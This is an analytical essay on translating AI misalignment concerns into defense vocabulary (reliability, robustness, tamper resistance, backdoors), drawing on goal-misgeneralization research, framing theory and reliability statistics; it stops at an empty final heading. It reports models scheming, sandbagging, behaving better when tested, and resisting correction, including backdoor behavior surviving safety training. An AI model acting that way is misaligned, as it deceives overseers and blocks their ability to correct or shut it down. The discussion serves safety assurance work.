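# Presenting AI misalignment to defense audiences as reliability, assurance and tamper resistance

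## Misalignment and the defense vocabulary of dependable systems

In AI research, misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skillfully as before. It had learned to go right because going right had always led to the reward. No adversary had tampered with the game, the training data or the agent, and the scoring rule was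 correct throughout.

Some advocates of alignment research, the field that tries to prevent such failures, now present their concern to military and intelligence officials. They tend to use terms those officials already know, such as reliability, assurance, warfighter trust, tamper resistance and backdoors. Several of these terms are about defending systems against hostile states, but no hostile state was involved in the coin agent's failure. It is therefore unclear whether the concern keeps its meaning in this vocabulary or becomes a concern about enemies.

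### How training alone produces the wrong behavior

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the coin agent, scores what a model does and adjusts the model toward whatever raised the score. Sometimes the model learns to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a robotic arm that was supposed to learn grasping from the approval of human raters. The arm instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it had a grip.

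The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also uses the term "reward hacking." It lists the term in its glossary and makes detecting reward hacking a key task in testing reinforcement-learning systems. It also gives a simpler, hypothetical example of a badly chosen objective, involving a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will heavily penalize every missed attack, and the sensor may produce so many false alarms that troops cannot use it on a mission.

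The coin agent is a case of goal misgeneralization. The score is right, but under the training conditions an agent can earn it by pursuing either of two goals, and the model learns the unintended one. Langosco and colleagues write R for the intended objective and R′ for the objective that the agent's behavior appears to serve. Goal misgeneralization occurs when conditions change after training and the agent scores low on R but still acts capably in the direction of R′. A low score doesn't show that the agent is acting capably, since an agent that blunders into a pit also scores badly, so they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from an agent with some goal, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. p_dev(τ) is the probability if it came from a device that optimizes nothing. If the score is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on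 average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

This failure requires two conditions, and neither is unusual. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. Most practical problems call for varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. The conditions do not guarantee the failure. Much depends on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the real goal, as "go right" apparently was.

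Other researchers have reproduced the result. In one replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, only slightly more often than a script that chose among rightward moves at random, which got it 55.50 percent of the time. The agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any pursuit of the coin, could plausibly explain the gap.

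Varying the training levels helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to pursue them anywhere. Both fixes require someone to notice that the coin's position was predictable during training.

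The coin agent has no concept of being watched. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about deception and oversight, and researchers worry that they might scheme. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) uses "scheming" for a model's pursuit of misaligned goals while hiding its true abilities or objectives. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this behavior. A scheming model might deliberately answer test questions wrongly to look less capable, which is known as sandbagging. When Pistillo and Stix wrote the paper, researchers had observed scheming in controlled settings where the experimenter supplied the misaligned goal, but had only preliminary evidence of it in models that were not given one.

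Evaluation awareness is a separate difficulty that makes scheming harder to find. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its behavior in the test may not predict its behavior in use. This matters even if the model is not scheming, as long as it behaves better whenever a situation looks like a test.

### Adversarial compromise

Everything described so far happens without an attacker. In adversarial compromise, a system behaves wrongly because someone attacked its data, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its inputs or its supply chain. The Department of Defense glossary that covers reward hacking also defines two common forms. Data poisoning is deliberate corruption of the data used to build a model, in a way that developers may overlook. Adversarial instances are inputs crafted to fool a finished model, such as camouflage that would not confuse a person but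 defeats an image recognizer.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. A natural trojan is a similar weakness that a model learns from ordinary training data, with no attacker involved. Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its intended behavior when someone tries to alter it.

Writers use "misalignment" in different ways. Pistillo and Stix also count deliberate cases, such as when an insider poisons a model so that a trigger sets off misaligned behavior. That is reasonable, since the poisoned model does pursue something its operators never intended. But it means an official can't tell from the word alone whether the problem requires an enemy. In this report, the *non-adversarial core* of misalignment is the part that requires no enemy, which is that training alone can produce a system that acts against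 its operators' intent.

Developers and operators can also have different intentions for a model. A model may conflict with a government user who wants help with intelligence gathering or weapons research because it faithfully follows its developer's rules. This conflict can also arise without an attacker, and a developer and a general might disagree about whether the model had failed.

### Dependability in Pentagon terms

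The defense side has its own definitions, most of them from the business of testing and buying equipment. (An executive order of 2025 gave the Department of Defense the further name Department of War. Documents since then use both names for the same institution.)

*Reliability* and *governability* come from the five AI principles in the Department of Defense's 2020 release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Under "reliable," the department promises to give each AI capability explicit, well-defined uses and to test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. According to the 2025 guidebook, as quoted by Pistillo and Stix, a reliable system should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and be just as consistent in avoiding undesirable behavior. Traditional reliability engineering measures the average time between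 breakdowns, which suits machines that wear out, as software does not. The department also warns testers that the timing and size of machine-learning systems' errors are unpredictable.

Governability concerns what people can do once something has gone wrong. The Department of Defense has committed to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate when they show "unintended behavior." A drone that often loses its way but always returns when recalled is unreliable but still governable. A scheming model threatens both reliability and governability, because operators may not notice its misbehavior or be able to stop it.

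*Test and evaluation* checks whether a system has these qualities. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building the system, largely under controlled conditions. Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for it for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers cannot try everything, so they traditionally choose a spread of conditions and assume that performance varies smoothly in between. The Department of Defense cautions that machine-learning models often break this assumption because small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and that the usual statistical designs make such systems look more predictable than they are. Its remedy is to characterize worst-case behavior separately, with testers who actively search for failures. The coin agent illustrates a further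 limit, because it would have passed any number of test levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

The testing is meant to provide *assurance*. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. An assurance case is the set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that supports such a decision. His definition of trustworthiness matches the guidebook's account of reliable behavior almost word for word, but adds that the people who work with the system must dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that requires sudden action from a driver after hours of boredom does not meet this condition, however good its software is.

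Trust, in the ordinary sense, is a user's attitude, and it can be mistaken. In defense writing, the word usually appears alongside *warfighter*, the Pentagon's term for a service member who fights. Testers want *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how dependable the system is. A soldier who switches off a good system loses its benefit, and one who relies on a bad system may die. Tate objects to the popular idea that engineers can "build in" trust, and gives an example of how trust can differ from evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Regulators could not use that as evidence of safety, but it may well have reassured passengers.

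People in defense use these terms for different decisions. Program managers, who run acquisitions, have to trade capability against risk, cost and schedule. Government test teams, for whom the Department of Defense wrote the guidebook, give them the evidence. Commanders need assurance before they deploy a system, and operators need to know when to rely on it. Research agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pay for methods that testers do not yet have. Congress has to be persuaded that the money is well spent.

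### Three translations and a check

Advocates have carried misalignment into this vocabulary in roughly three ways. The coin agent fits all of them, after a fashion.

| Translation | Defense terms | The coin agent in these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment as unreliability or lack of user trust | reliability, assurance, calibrated trust | It performs well in the levels where testers tried it and badly elsewhere, so users should not rely on it there |
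| Misalignment as vulnerability to manipulation | tamper resistance, robustness, data poisoning | An opponent who can move the coin can make the agent run past it |
| Misalignment as something like an implanted backdoor | backdoor, trojan, trigger | An unusual coin position acts as a trigger for behavior that had stayed hidden |

None of these descriptions is false, but an official would turn to a test range, a security office, or a laboratory that scans models for triggers, depending on which description they were given.

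A translation of misalignment into defense vocabulary can be judged by whether it preserves three features, adapted from CNAS: misalignment can arise without an enemy, it can stay invisible in testing, and it can do more harm as the system becomes more capable. The third feature distinguishes it most clearly from ordinary malfunction. Engineers expect a better navigation system to get lost less often, but a more capable misaligned coin agent would reach the wrong end of the level more efficiently. Langosco and colleagues make the general point that an agent with a wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while failures of skill carry only the risks of incompetence.

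A translation keeps the non-adversarial core if its text, test or program still allows for all three features. This standard is deliberately modest, since a contract clause can allow for a failure that nobody planted without mentioning misalignment or describing how training goes wrong. A clause that asked only for proof that no outsider had corrupted the training data would not meet it, because the coin agent's developers could truthfully supply that proof and the agent would still run past the coin. The standard has to apply to the text, the test and the program separately, because a broadly worded policy can lead to a narrow test.

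Advocates have practical reasons to present misalignment in defense terms, starting with access to officials. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to refine their guidance on AI assurance, and Pistillo and Stix addressed their memorandum to the officials who would write it. Their proposal gives testable content to "reliable" and "governable," so nobody has to adopt a new principle. They also appeal to the officials' existing interests, arguing that if a model seems unreliable, decision makers will not adopt it, users will mistrust it and Congress will not fund it.

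Research funding is another reason. Companies competing for customers may underinvest in alignment, and a defense agency that sees alignment as part of its mission can fund the work they neglect.

Defense testing institutions already have staff, ranges and a recognized place in the buying process. The Air Force Test Center dates from 1951, when, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the service wanted consistent testing of its aircraft and missiles and fewer aircraft mishaps. An advocate who describes scheming as a reliability problem can ask such institutions to add a test for it to an existing program. Pistillo and Stix propose such tests, first during development and then under realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes tasks and unclassified information.

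## Frame bridging: what social movement theory predicts

Sociologists who study protest have a theory about how movements restate their cause in other people's terms. It began with Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), who had done field research on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, they argued that people take part in a movement only when their own interests and beliefs fit its goals and activities. Organizers often have to create this fit, which the theory calls *frame alignment* (the term is unrelated to AI alignment).

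A frame is a way of interpreting events. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose work supplied the concept, wrote that frames let people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" events around them. When a drone veers off course, one officer may see a jamming attack and another a software fault, and they will report it to different offices. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research that followed and explains that activists build frames that simplify the world in order to win recruits, gain the sympathy of bystanders and discourage opponents. Activists can't impose these frames, because the people who use a shared frame negotiate it among themselves.

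Advocates of alignment research are mostly researchers and policy analysts trying to persuade officials. Social movement theory covers part of this work, since it also deals with groups that seek money and elite support. But most of its evidence concerns people deciding whether to take part in a movement, not officials deciding whether to pay for a test.

### Four ways of aligning frames

*Frame bridging* links two frames that have compatible beliefs but that nobody has connected. In the late 1980s, West German activists campaigning against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. Benford and Snow suspected that bridging was among the most common strategies, although few researchers had examined it systematically.

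*Frame amplification* strengthens or embellishes a value the audience already holds. White separatists in the United States, for example, tried to shed the stigma of white supremacy by speaking of love, pride and "heritage preservation." Most people who value those things would reject the separatists' program, so two groups' use of the same words is poor evidence that they want the same things.

In *frame extension*, a movement widens its stated concerns to include matters that potential supporters care about. The American Federation of Labor did this between 1881 and 1955, apparently under pressure from market and political institutions.

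*Frame transformation* means changing an old understanding or creating a new one. A Black feminist collective tried to replace racist and sexist myths about rape with its own account, and cited FBI statistics and social science research to make that account credible.

Of the four processes, bridging and amplification work with what the audience already believes, while extension requires the movement to take on something new. Transformation is the hardest to achieve because the audience has to give up a belief.

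### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

Activists have to tell people what is wrong and what caused it, what to do about it, and why they should act. Benford and Snow call these tasks diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing. The idea is older than their work. *Soc 924*, a reading list for a University of Wisconsin–Madison course on social movements, traces it to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson.

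People can agree that a problem exists and still disagree about its cause. Peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war, but they fought bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated world order, the United States or the Soviet Union. Some of these causes, such as the Soviet Union, are opponents with intentions, and others, such as runaway technology, are not. Anyone who describes misalignment to a defense audience faces a similar choice about whether to present the AI as an opponent with intentions.

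Benford and Snow report some evidence that a group's diagnosis of a problem's cause narrows the solutions it considers reasonable, but they say this still needs research.

In the disarmament movement, activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. Defense vocabulary may help alignment advocates with this problem because it presents an alarming prospect as a testing job that an institution knows how to assign.

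### What makes a frame resonate

A frame *resonates* when it works on its intended audience. Benford and Snow say resonance depends on the frame's credibility and its salience, meaning how much it matters to that audience.

Credibility depends partly on consistency. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, described its direct action as nonviolent but used tactics that violated the traditional principles of nonviolence, which limited its prospects of wider support. An advocate who tells officers that the danger is foreign sabotage but tells fellow researchers that it is training itself risks losing credibility in the same way once each audience reads what the other was told.

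The audience must also see something in the world that it accepts as evidence, even if that evidence is unsound. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult, for example, killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft was following a comet. Defense officials have long experience of enemies who jam, deceive and break into systems, whereas the coin agent is a laboratory result from a video game. Officials may therefore find an account based on enemy action more credible, regardless of which problem is larger.

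Who delivers the message also matters. Peace groups featured former members of the defense establishment as speakers, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg.

A frame's salience depends on how central the relevant beliefs are to people's lives, and on whether the frame fits their experience and their culture's familiar stories. After the fall of communism, for example, many Czech women rejected the goal of women's equality. The old regime had imposed paid employment on them, and they associated the goal with exhaustion, workplace discrimination and an unpopular government.

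*What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that, among protest participants, frames that held a specific person or organization responsible resonated more than frames that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. Frames that appealed to everyday life also resonated more than abstract or technical ones. If officials react as protesters do, "a hostile state poisoned the data," which names a culprit, will persuade them more easily than "training produced a goal that nobody intended," which is technical and blames an intangible cause. Officials may react differently, since test engineers work every day on faults that nobody intended. Experiments with security messages are a more direct guide to defense audiences.

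### Whether the two frames are compatible

Bridging requires two frames that are already compatible. Many defense officials are familiar with the idea that an enemy may make a system fail, whereas advocates warn that the system may fail even if no enemy interferes with it.

These statements are compatible, since one model could contain a planted backdoor and also have learned the wrong goal in training. So far this looks like bridging, because people who hold either frame want a system that does what its commanders intend, and they often work in institutions that have little to do with each other.

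The difficulty is that the enemy frame can come with a further belief, that a system is sound if nobody has tampered with it. This is a natural assumption in security work, where an office checks the suppliers, the data and the people with access, and clears the system if it finds nothing. The coin agent would pass all of these checks. The belief is incompatible with the core of misalignment, which involves no adversary, so advocates would have to persuade such an official to give it up, which is frame transformation rather than bridging.

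The same briefing can therefore involve different framing processes for different listeners. Test engineers expect systems to fail without an attacker, and the Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook already lists reward hacking as something they should look for. An advocate who talks to them about reliability is bridging, or only amplifying a concern they have. An advocate who offers a security office help against tampering or planted triggers is extending the movement's frame to cover the office's problem. The advocate may be sincere, since tampering is a real danger, but extension doesn't change what officials there believe about systems no one has tampered with.

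To find out which has happened, an advocate could ask the official after the briefing whether they would still want the test if someone could prove that nobody had interfered with the model. An official who says yes has accepted that a model can be misaligned without an adversary, while one who says no has agreed only to a security measure.

### The same remedy for different reasons

Advocates might reply that the official's reasons don't matter if the official funds the right work. For example, a counterintelligence officer may support a grant for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find a trigger that someone planted, while an alignment researcher may support the same grant to find a goal that emerged from training.

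Movements have built such coalitions. In Catalonia, Catholics and Marxists united against Franco, according to a study listed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the American movement against the death penalty, abolitionists wanted to end the punishment, while litigators tried to save their clients one at a time. The two groups disagreed about remedies and techniques, but each recognized that it needed the other.

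A campaign to have Ontario fund separate religious schools comes closer to what alignment advocates are doing. The activists knew that multiculturalism was gaining political support, so they presented religion as a culture in need of protection. They also argued that parents should be free to choose a school. A legislator who didn't care about religious education could support the policy on either ground.

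This is a good argument, but it works better for schools than for tests. A religious school teaches much the same lessons whatever reason the legislature had for funding it, but the purpose of a test affects what the testers look for and when they stop. A team worried about backdoors can plant triggers in some models, measure how many its scanner finds, and call the scanner a success if it finds nearly all of them. The scanner can pass without detecting a goal that nobody planted. A team worried about misgeneralization would vary the conditions that stayed constant during training, as researchers did when they moved the coin, and would have no attacker to imitate.

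A shared remedy can therefore be enough for a coalition if the partners specify it in enough detail to serve both diagnoses. A grant for "interpretability" would need to be more specific, for example by requiring tests on models with no planted trigger. The study of the Catalan coalition attributes its unity to several alignment processes that converged on a common frame, not to shared tactics alone.

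### What can go wrong for the movement

One hazard is dilution, in which a movement joins a broader frame and its own concern fades. Sociologists call a frame broad enough for several movements to use a *master frame*. In Chile in the 1950s and 1960s, the left's master frame covered only working-class issues and did not accommodate feminism. The state later repressed that frame, and in the 1980s a "return to democracy" frame emerged with room for feminist and other claims. By analogy, a defense frame about enemy attacks has little room for misalignment, so the concern could disappear without anyone arguing against it. A frame about dependable systems has more room.

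Another danger is co-optation, in which an institution takes up a movement's language, people or proposals but continues to pursue its own aims. Dilution can happen through the movement's own choices, but in co-optation someone else gains control over what the words mean. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Framing Social Policy*, advice for charities that deal with the press, asserts, rather than shows, that accepting the dominant frame is itself a political act and reinforces the status quo. A study of the American civil rights movement offers firmer support. It concluded that the movement's "rights" frame and integrationist ideology emerged because of who controlled the funding, which organizations could win favor with political elites, and which ones those elites repressed, not because they had the greatest cultural resonance. Defense money could similarly shape the priorities of a field that comes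 to rely on it.

Benford and Snow also describe how ideas spread between groups, which helps to explain how an institution gains this control. In *strategic fitting*, an idea's promoters tailor it to a new audience. In *strategic selection*, the adopters choose what to borrow and adapt it themselves. Gay and lesbian groups, for instance, took the concept of sexual terrorism from the women's movement and used it to define antigay violence as a social problem. Advocates who write a memorandum for the Pentagon can tailor their ideas to it, but the Pentagon chooses which ones to adopt, and it can take a method for finding backdoors without the argument that models may go wrong on their own.

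Translation also causes disputes inside movements. In both the disarmament movement and a campaign to reform the Catholic liturgy, efforts to extend the frame led to disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and found disagreements throughout the movement, some about what was true and others about how to present it. He concluded that these disputes both harmed and helped the movement. For alignment advocates, a colleague who keeps objecting that the briefing has become mostly about the enemy may be useful.

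Some speakers refuse to adapt their ideas to their audience. Research on feminists in the American and German abortion debates (also listed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison) found that an idea could resonate in one country and be radical in the other, and that some activists preferred the radical position.

The remaining hazard is that the original supporters leave, which could happen in alignment research if some of its people object to military work. However, the cases in Benford and Snow are better evidence of conflict than of departures. The closest case is the American labor movement between 1866 and 1886, whose members extended the frame in ways its leaders disliked, making the movement less stable. In the defense case, researchers and think tanks are choosing the new vocabulary themselves, not being pushed into it by ordinary members.

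### How far the theory can predict

The best evidence that framing affects results comes from a study of 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities. The researchers compared the organizations' structure, tactics, political circumstances and framing, and found six combinations of conditions that led to success. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three. This gives advocates some reason to state the cause of misalignment clearly instead of leaving it vague to avoid friction. Benford and Snow point out that this is a single study, and its subjects were also very different from defense audiences.

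The theory is weak at predicting who will win an argument over framing. Benford and Snow complain that much of the research amounts to claiming that the winners had the most resonant frame, which is circular if winning is the only evidence of resonance. Few researchers have studied failed attempts at framing. Benford (1997), in a critique of the approach he helped found, had already called for systematic empirical studies.

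Events can also overturn a frame. In Cincinnati before the Civil War, riots over abolitionism changed which arguments people found convincing and limited what activists could do next. A serious accident with no attacker involved might do more than years of briefings to change officials' assumptions about systems no one has tampered with, while a successful enemy attack might reinforce those assumptions. Advocates cannot use the theory to predict which will happen first.

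The theory also does not address whether a diagnosis is true. In this literature, credibility means that an audience believes the evidence. A translation could succeed by every measure the theory offers, winning funding, allies and favorable language in official guidance, while losing the idea that training can go wrong on its own.

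## What each translation keeps and loses, by argument

Part of what a translation loses can be deduced by logic alone. Reliability testing, robust training, tamper resistance and backdoor detection all depend on assumptions, some of which fail for a system that learned the wrong goal from data nobody had tampered with.

### Reliability and clean test records

Testers who run a system 3,000 times without a failure can put an upper limit on how often it fails, though they can't conclude that it never does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients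 without seeing a particular complication. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. At that upper limit, a military unit that gave the system 100,000 tasks could expect about 100 failures.

This reasoning holds only if the trials resemble use. Suppose the system fails only under a condition that never came up in testing, as the coin agent did when the coin moved. If that condition occurs in 2 percent of real tasks and the system fails in half of those, it fails 1 percent of the time, or 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks. Testers would have seen none of these failures, even with a million more trials under the old conditions. By contrast, an ordinary fault that appears 1 percent of the time in both tests and use has less than a one in ten trillion chance of being missed in 3,000 trials.

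The variety of the trials therefore matters more than their number. If the testers had included the troublesome condition in just 30 of their 3,000 trials, they would have expected 15 failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in a billion. But they would have had to think of the condition first. Evaluation awareness, which researchers have measured in recent models, makes this harder because the condition that matters is the absence of a test, which testers can't include in a test. They have to build trials that the model does not recognize as trials, or monitor it in actual use.

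The standard mathematics treats p as constant. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli explain why software can be said to have a failure rate even though its faults are present from the start. It appears to fail at random because its environment supplies varying inputs, some of which trigger a fault. They note that if p changes during a mission, engineers need even more testing than the paper's already discouraging estimates. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test is an even harder case, because testing changes p.

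Their figures concern systems such as flight controls, for which engineers may want a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. Defense engineers thus had reasons to distrust a clean test record long before anyone raised misalignment, which makes them a better audience for this translation than the simple statistics imply.

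### Redundancy and shared goals

Engineers also build dependable systems from less dependable parts by running several in parallel and comparing the results. If three units each fail 1 percent of the time, and one unit's failure makes another's no more likely, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A majority-vote system fails whenever two or more units fail at once. Butler and Finelli give the probability of this as 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that a single unit fails, or about three in 10,000 for these units.

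Three copies of one model are not independent in this way. If the model has learned a wrong goal, an input that causes an error in one copy is likely to cause the same error in all of them, and the vote will be unanimous. The copies may fail together nearly 1 percent of the time, almost 10,000 times as often as the independent units. Even if only a tenth of each unit's failures share a cause with the others, all three fail together about once in a thousand tasks.

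A buyer might respond by ordering the three units from different suppliers. Knight and Leveson tested a similar idea on a military problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Across a million test cases, six programs never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes.

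AI models show the same pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among the programs. Voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 percent.

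Buying more capable models may make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. This also affects oversight, because when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given and so overrated models less accurate than itself. The number of suppliers may therefore overstate a system's diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

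These studies measured programming bugs and wrong answers, so they do not establish that models from different companies learn the same unintended goals. Copies of a single model have identical weights, so no experiment is needed to show that they share whatever goal training produced.

### What a broad definition of reliability can cover

An advocate could reply that all this is an objection to a testing method, not to the concept of reliability. The Pentagon's definition requires a system to dependably avoid undesirable behavior, which includes pursuing an unintended goal. The definition doesn't mention enemies, so it covers such behavior whether or not an enemy caused it, and it isn't limited to behavior testers have already seen. Pistillo and Stix build on this broad definition. They concede that they know of no evaluation that can positively guarantee a model's reliability, and propose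 something closer to a background check, in which evaluators look for evidence against the model.

I think the reply works for the definition but not for the usual measurement. -- 

A program manager who needs a number will probably ask for a failure rate, which leaves out the direction of the failures. CNAS gives the example of a logistics algorithm, which wastes some resources if it is merely imperfect but can create a systematic weakness if it is misaligned and consistently optimizes for the wrong thing. Suppose two such algorithms have the same failure rate, and each misplaces one truckload of supplies on each of 1,000 occasions. If the first algorithm is as likely to send a truckload too many as one too few, its errors mostly cancel and leave a depot about 30 truckloads out of balance. If the second algorithm's errors all go the same way, the depot is out by 1,000.

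A failure rate also leaves out severity. If a more capable version fails half as often but does ten times the damage each time, expected harm rises fivefold while the reported reliability improves. A reliability requirement can keep the concern that capability makes misalignment worse, but only if it covers the pattern and consequences of failures as well as their number.

Calibrated trust has a similar weakness, since users base their trust on the performance they have seen. CNAS describes growing pressure to give capable AI systems wider access to data, command systems and the open internet. Good performance under tight restrictions encourages people to loosen them, and the system then operates under conditions its record does not cover.

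### Robustness against the worst input

Advocates who present misalignment as vulnerability to manipulation can point to a well-developed technique called adversarial training, which prepares a model for the most damaging input an attacker could supply. Its objective is usually written like this:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈Δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An input x, such as a photograph, has a correct answer y, such as "tank." The attacker adds a change δ to the photograph from a set Δ of permitted changes. The loss L is the penalty for the answer that the model f_θ, with weights θ, gives for the altered photograph. "Max" selects the permitted change that produces the largest penalty. E averages these largest penalties over examples drawn from the distribution D, and "min" selects the weights that make the average as small as possible.

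The procedure protects whatever L specifies, even if L is wrong. For example, the Pentagon's hypothetical chemical sensor has a contract that rewards only a high detection rate. If the penalty is 100 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, the sensor does best by sounding the alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 101. If it is then trained against an enemy who can partly mask the chemical, more harmless-looking air samples could be masked attacks, so it has to sound the alarm for those too. The extra false alarms make the sensor even less useful to the troops, although it is more robust by the contract's measure.

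The coin agent's scoring rule was correct, but robust training could still have left its mistake in place. If D contains only levels with the coin at the far right, and Δ contains only small changes to the screen's colors, an agent that always runs right earns the reward under every permitted change, so training would make it run right more dependably. The formula allows D or Δ to include moved coins, which would expose the mistake, but someone has to add them.

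There is still a good argument for worst-case methods. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2024) points out that current alignment techniques are good at improving average performance in familiar conditions but give no good worst-case guarantees. A worst-case method also assumes less about the world. If a model withstands every change in Δ, it doesn't matter whether an enemy painted the tank or mud covered it. The attacker in the formula is only a way to find the most damaging input, so no actual enemy needs to exist.

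In a defense program, however, people are likely to fill Δ from a threat assessment, which lists what an enemy could do. It may omit changes that their own side makes, such as a new radio, a revised procedure or wider access to data. An advocate who wants robustness to include the non-adversarial core would have to ask for those changes to be listed in Δ explicitly. Evaluation awareness is harder to include, because nobody can list all the cues by which a model might recognize a test.

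### Tamper resistance and correction

Tamper resistance concerns changes to the model itself, rather than to its inputs, which are the concern of robustness. The military has good reasons to want it, since an enemy might capture a drone or steal a model's weights and retrain them.

Some protections control who may change a model. Encryption and digital signatures, for example, let the holder of a key update the weights and keep everyone else out. Other protections aim to make the model's behavior hard to alter even for someone who has the weights, which can also prevent the rightful operator from repairing it. Suppose a model keeps its behavior under any retraining that takes less than some amount of resources k. If the operator later finds a fault whose repair would take less than k, the repair will fail, because the protection blocks any change that small, whoever makes it.

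If tamper resistance means only that behavior survives retraining, a model that keeps a bad objective would score as highly as one that keeps a good objective. CNAS warns that a misaligned system may be more likely than a merely unreliable one to counteract attempts at correction, and cites an experiment in which planted harmful behavior survived safety training. Both the misaligned system and the model in the experiment would count as tamper resistant under this definition.

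Testers could try to confirm that a model's objective is right before they make the model hard to change. But testing can miss misalignment, so they might make an undetected fault hard to remove. To fix it, the operator would then need some advantage over an attacker, such as a secret key, much more computing power or the means to train a replacement.

Operators also change models for ordinary reasons. Pistillo and Stix report that defense agreements with AI companies in 2025 provided for custom models, including models retrained on the department's own data. If the developer had made its safety rules hard to remove, that protection might hinder this legitimate customer as well as a thief.

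Tamper resistance is easiest to defend as a translation when it is combined with governability. A model could be required to resist unauthorized changes, accept authorized ones, and keep its shutdown controls working no matter who tries to disable them, including the model itself. Pistillo and Stix recommend testing the control measures as well as the model, which would fit such a requirement. The requirement would preserve much of the original concern, but mostly through governability rather than tamper resistance. Shutdown also solves only part of the problem, because it protects a unit from a misaligned system but leaves the unit without that system.

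### The backdoor analogy as a formal game

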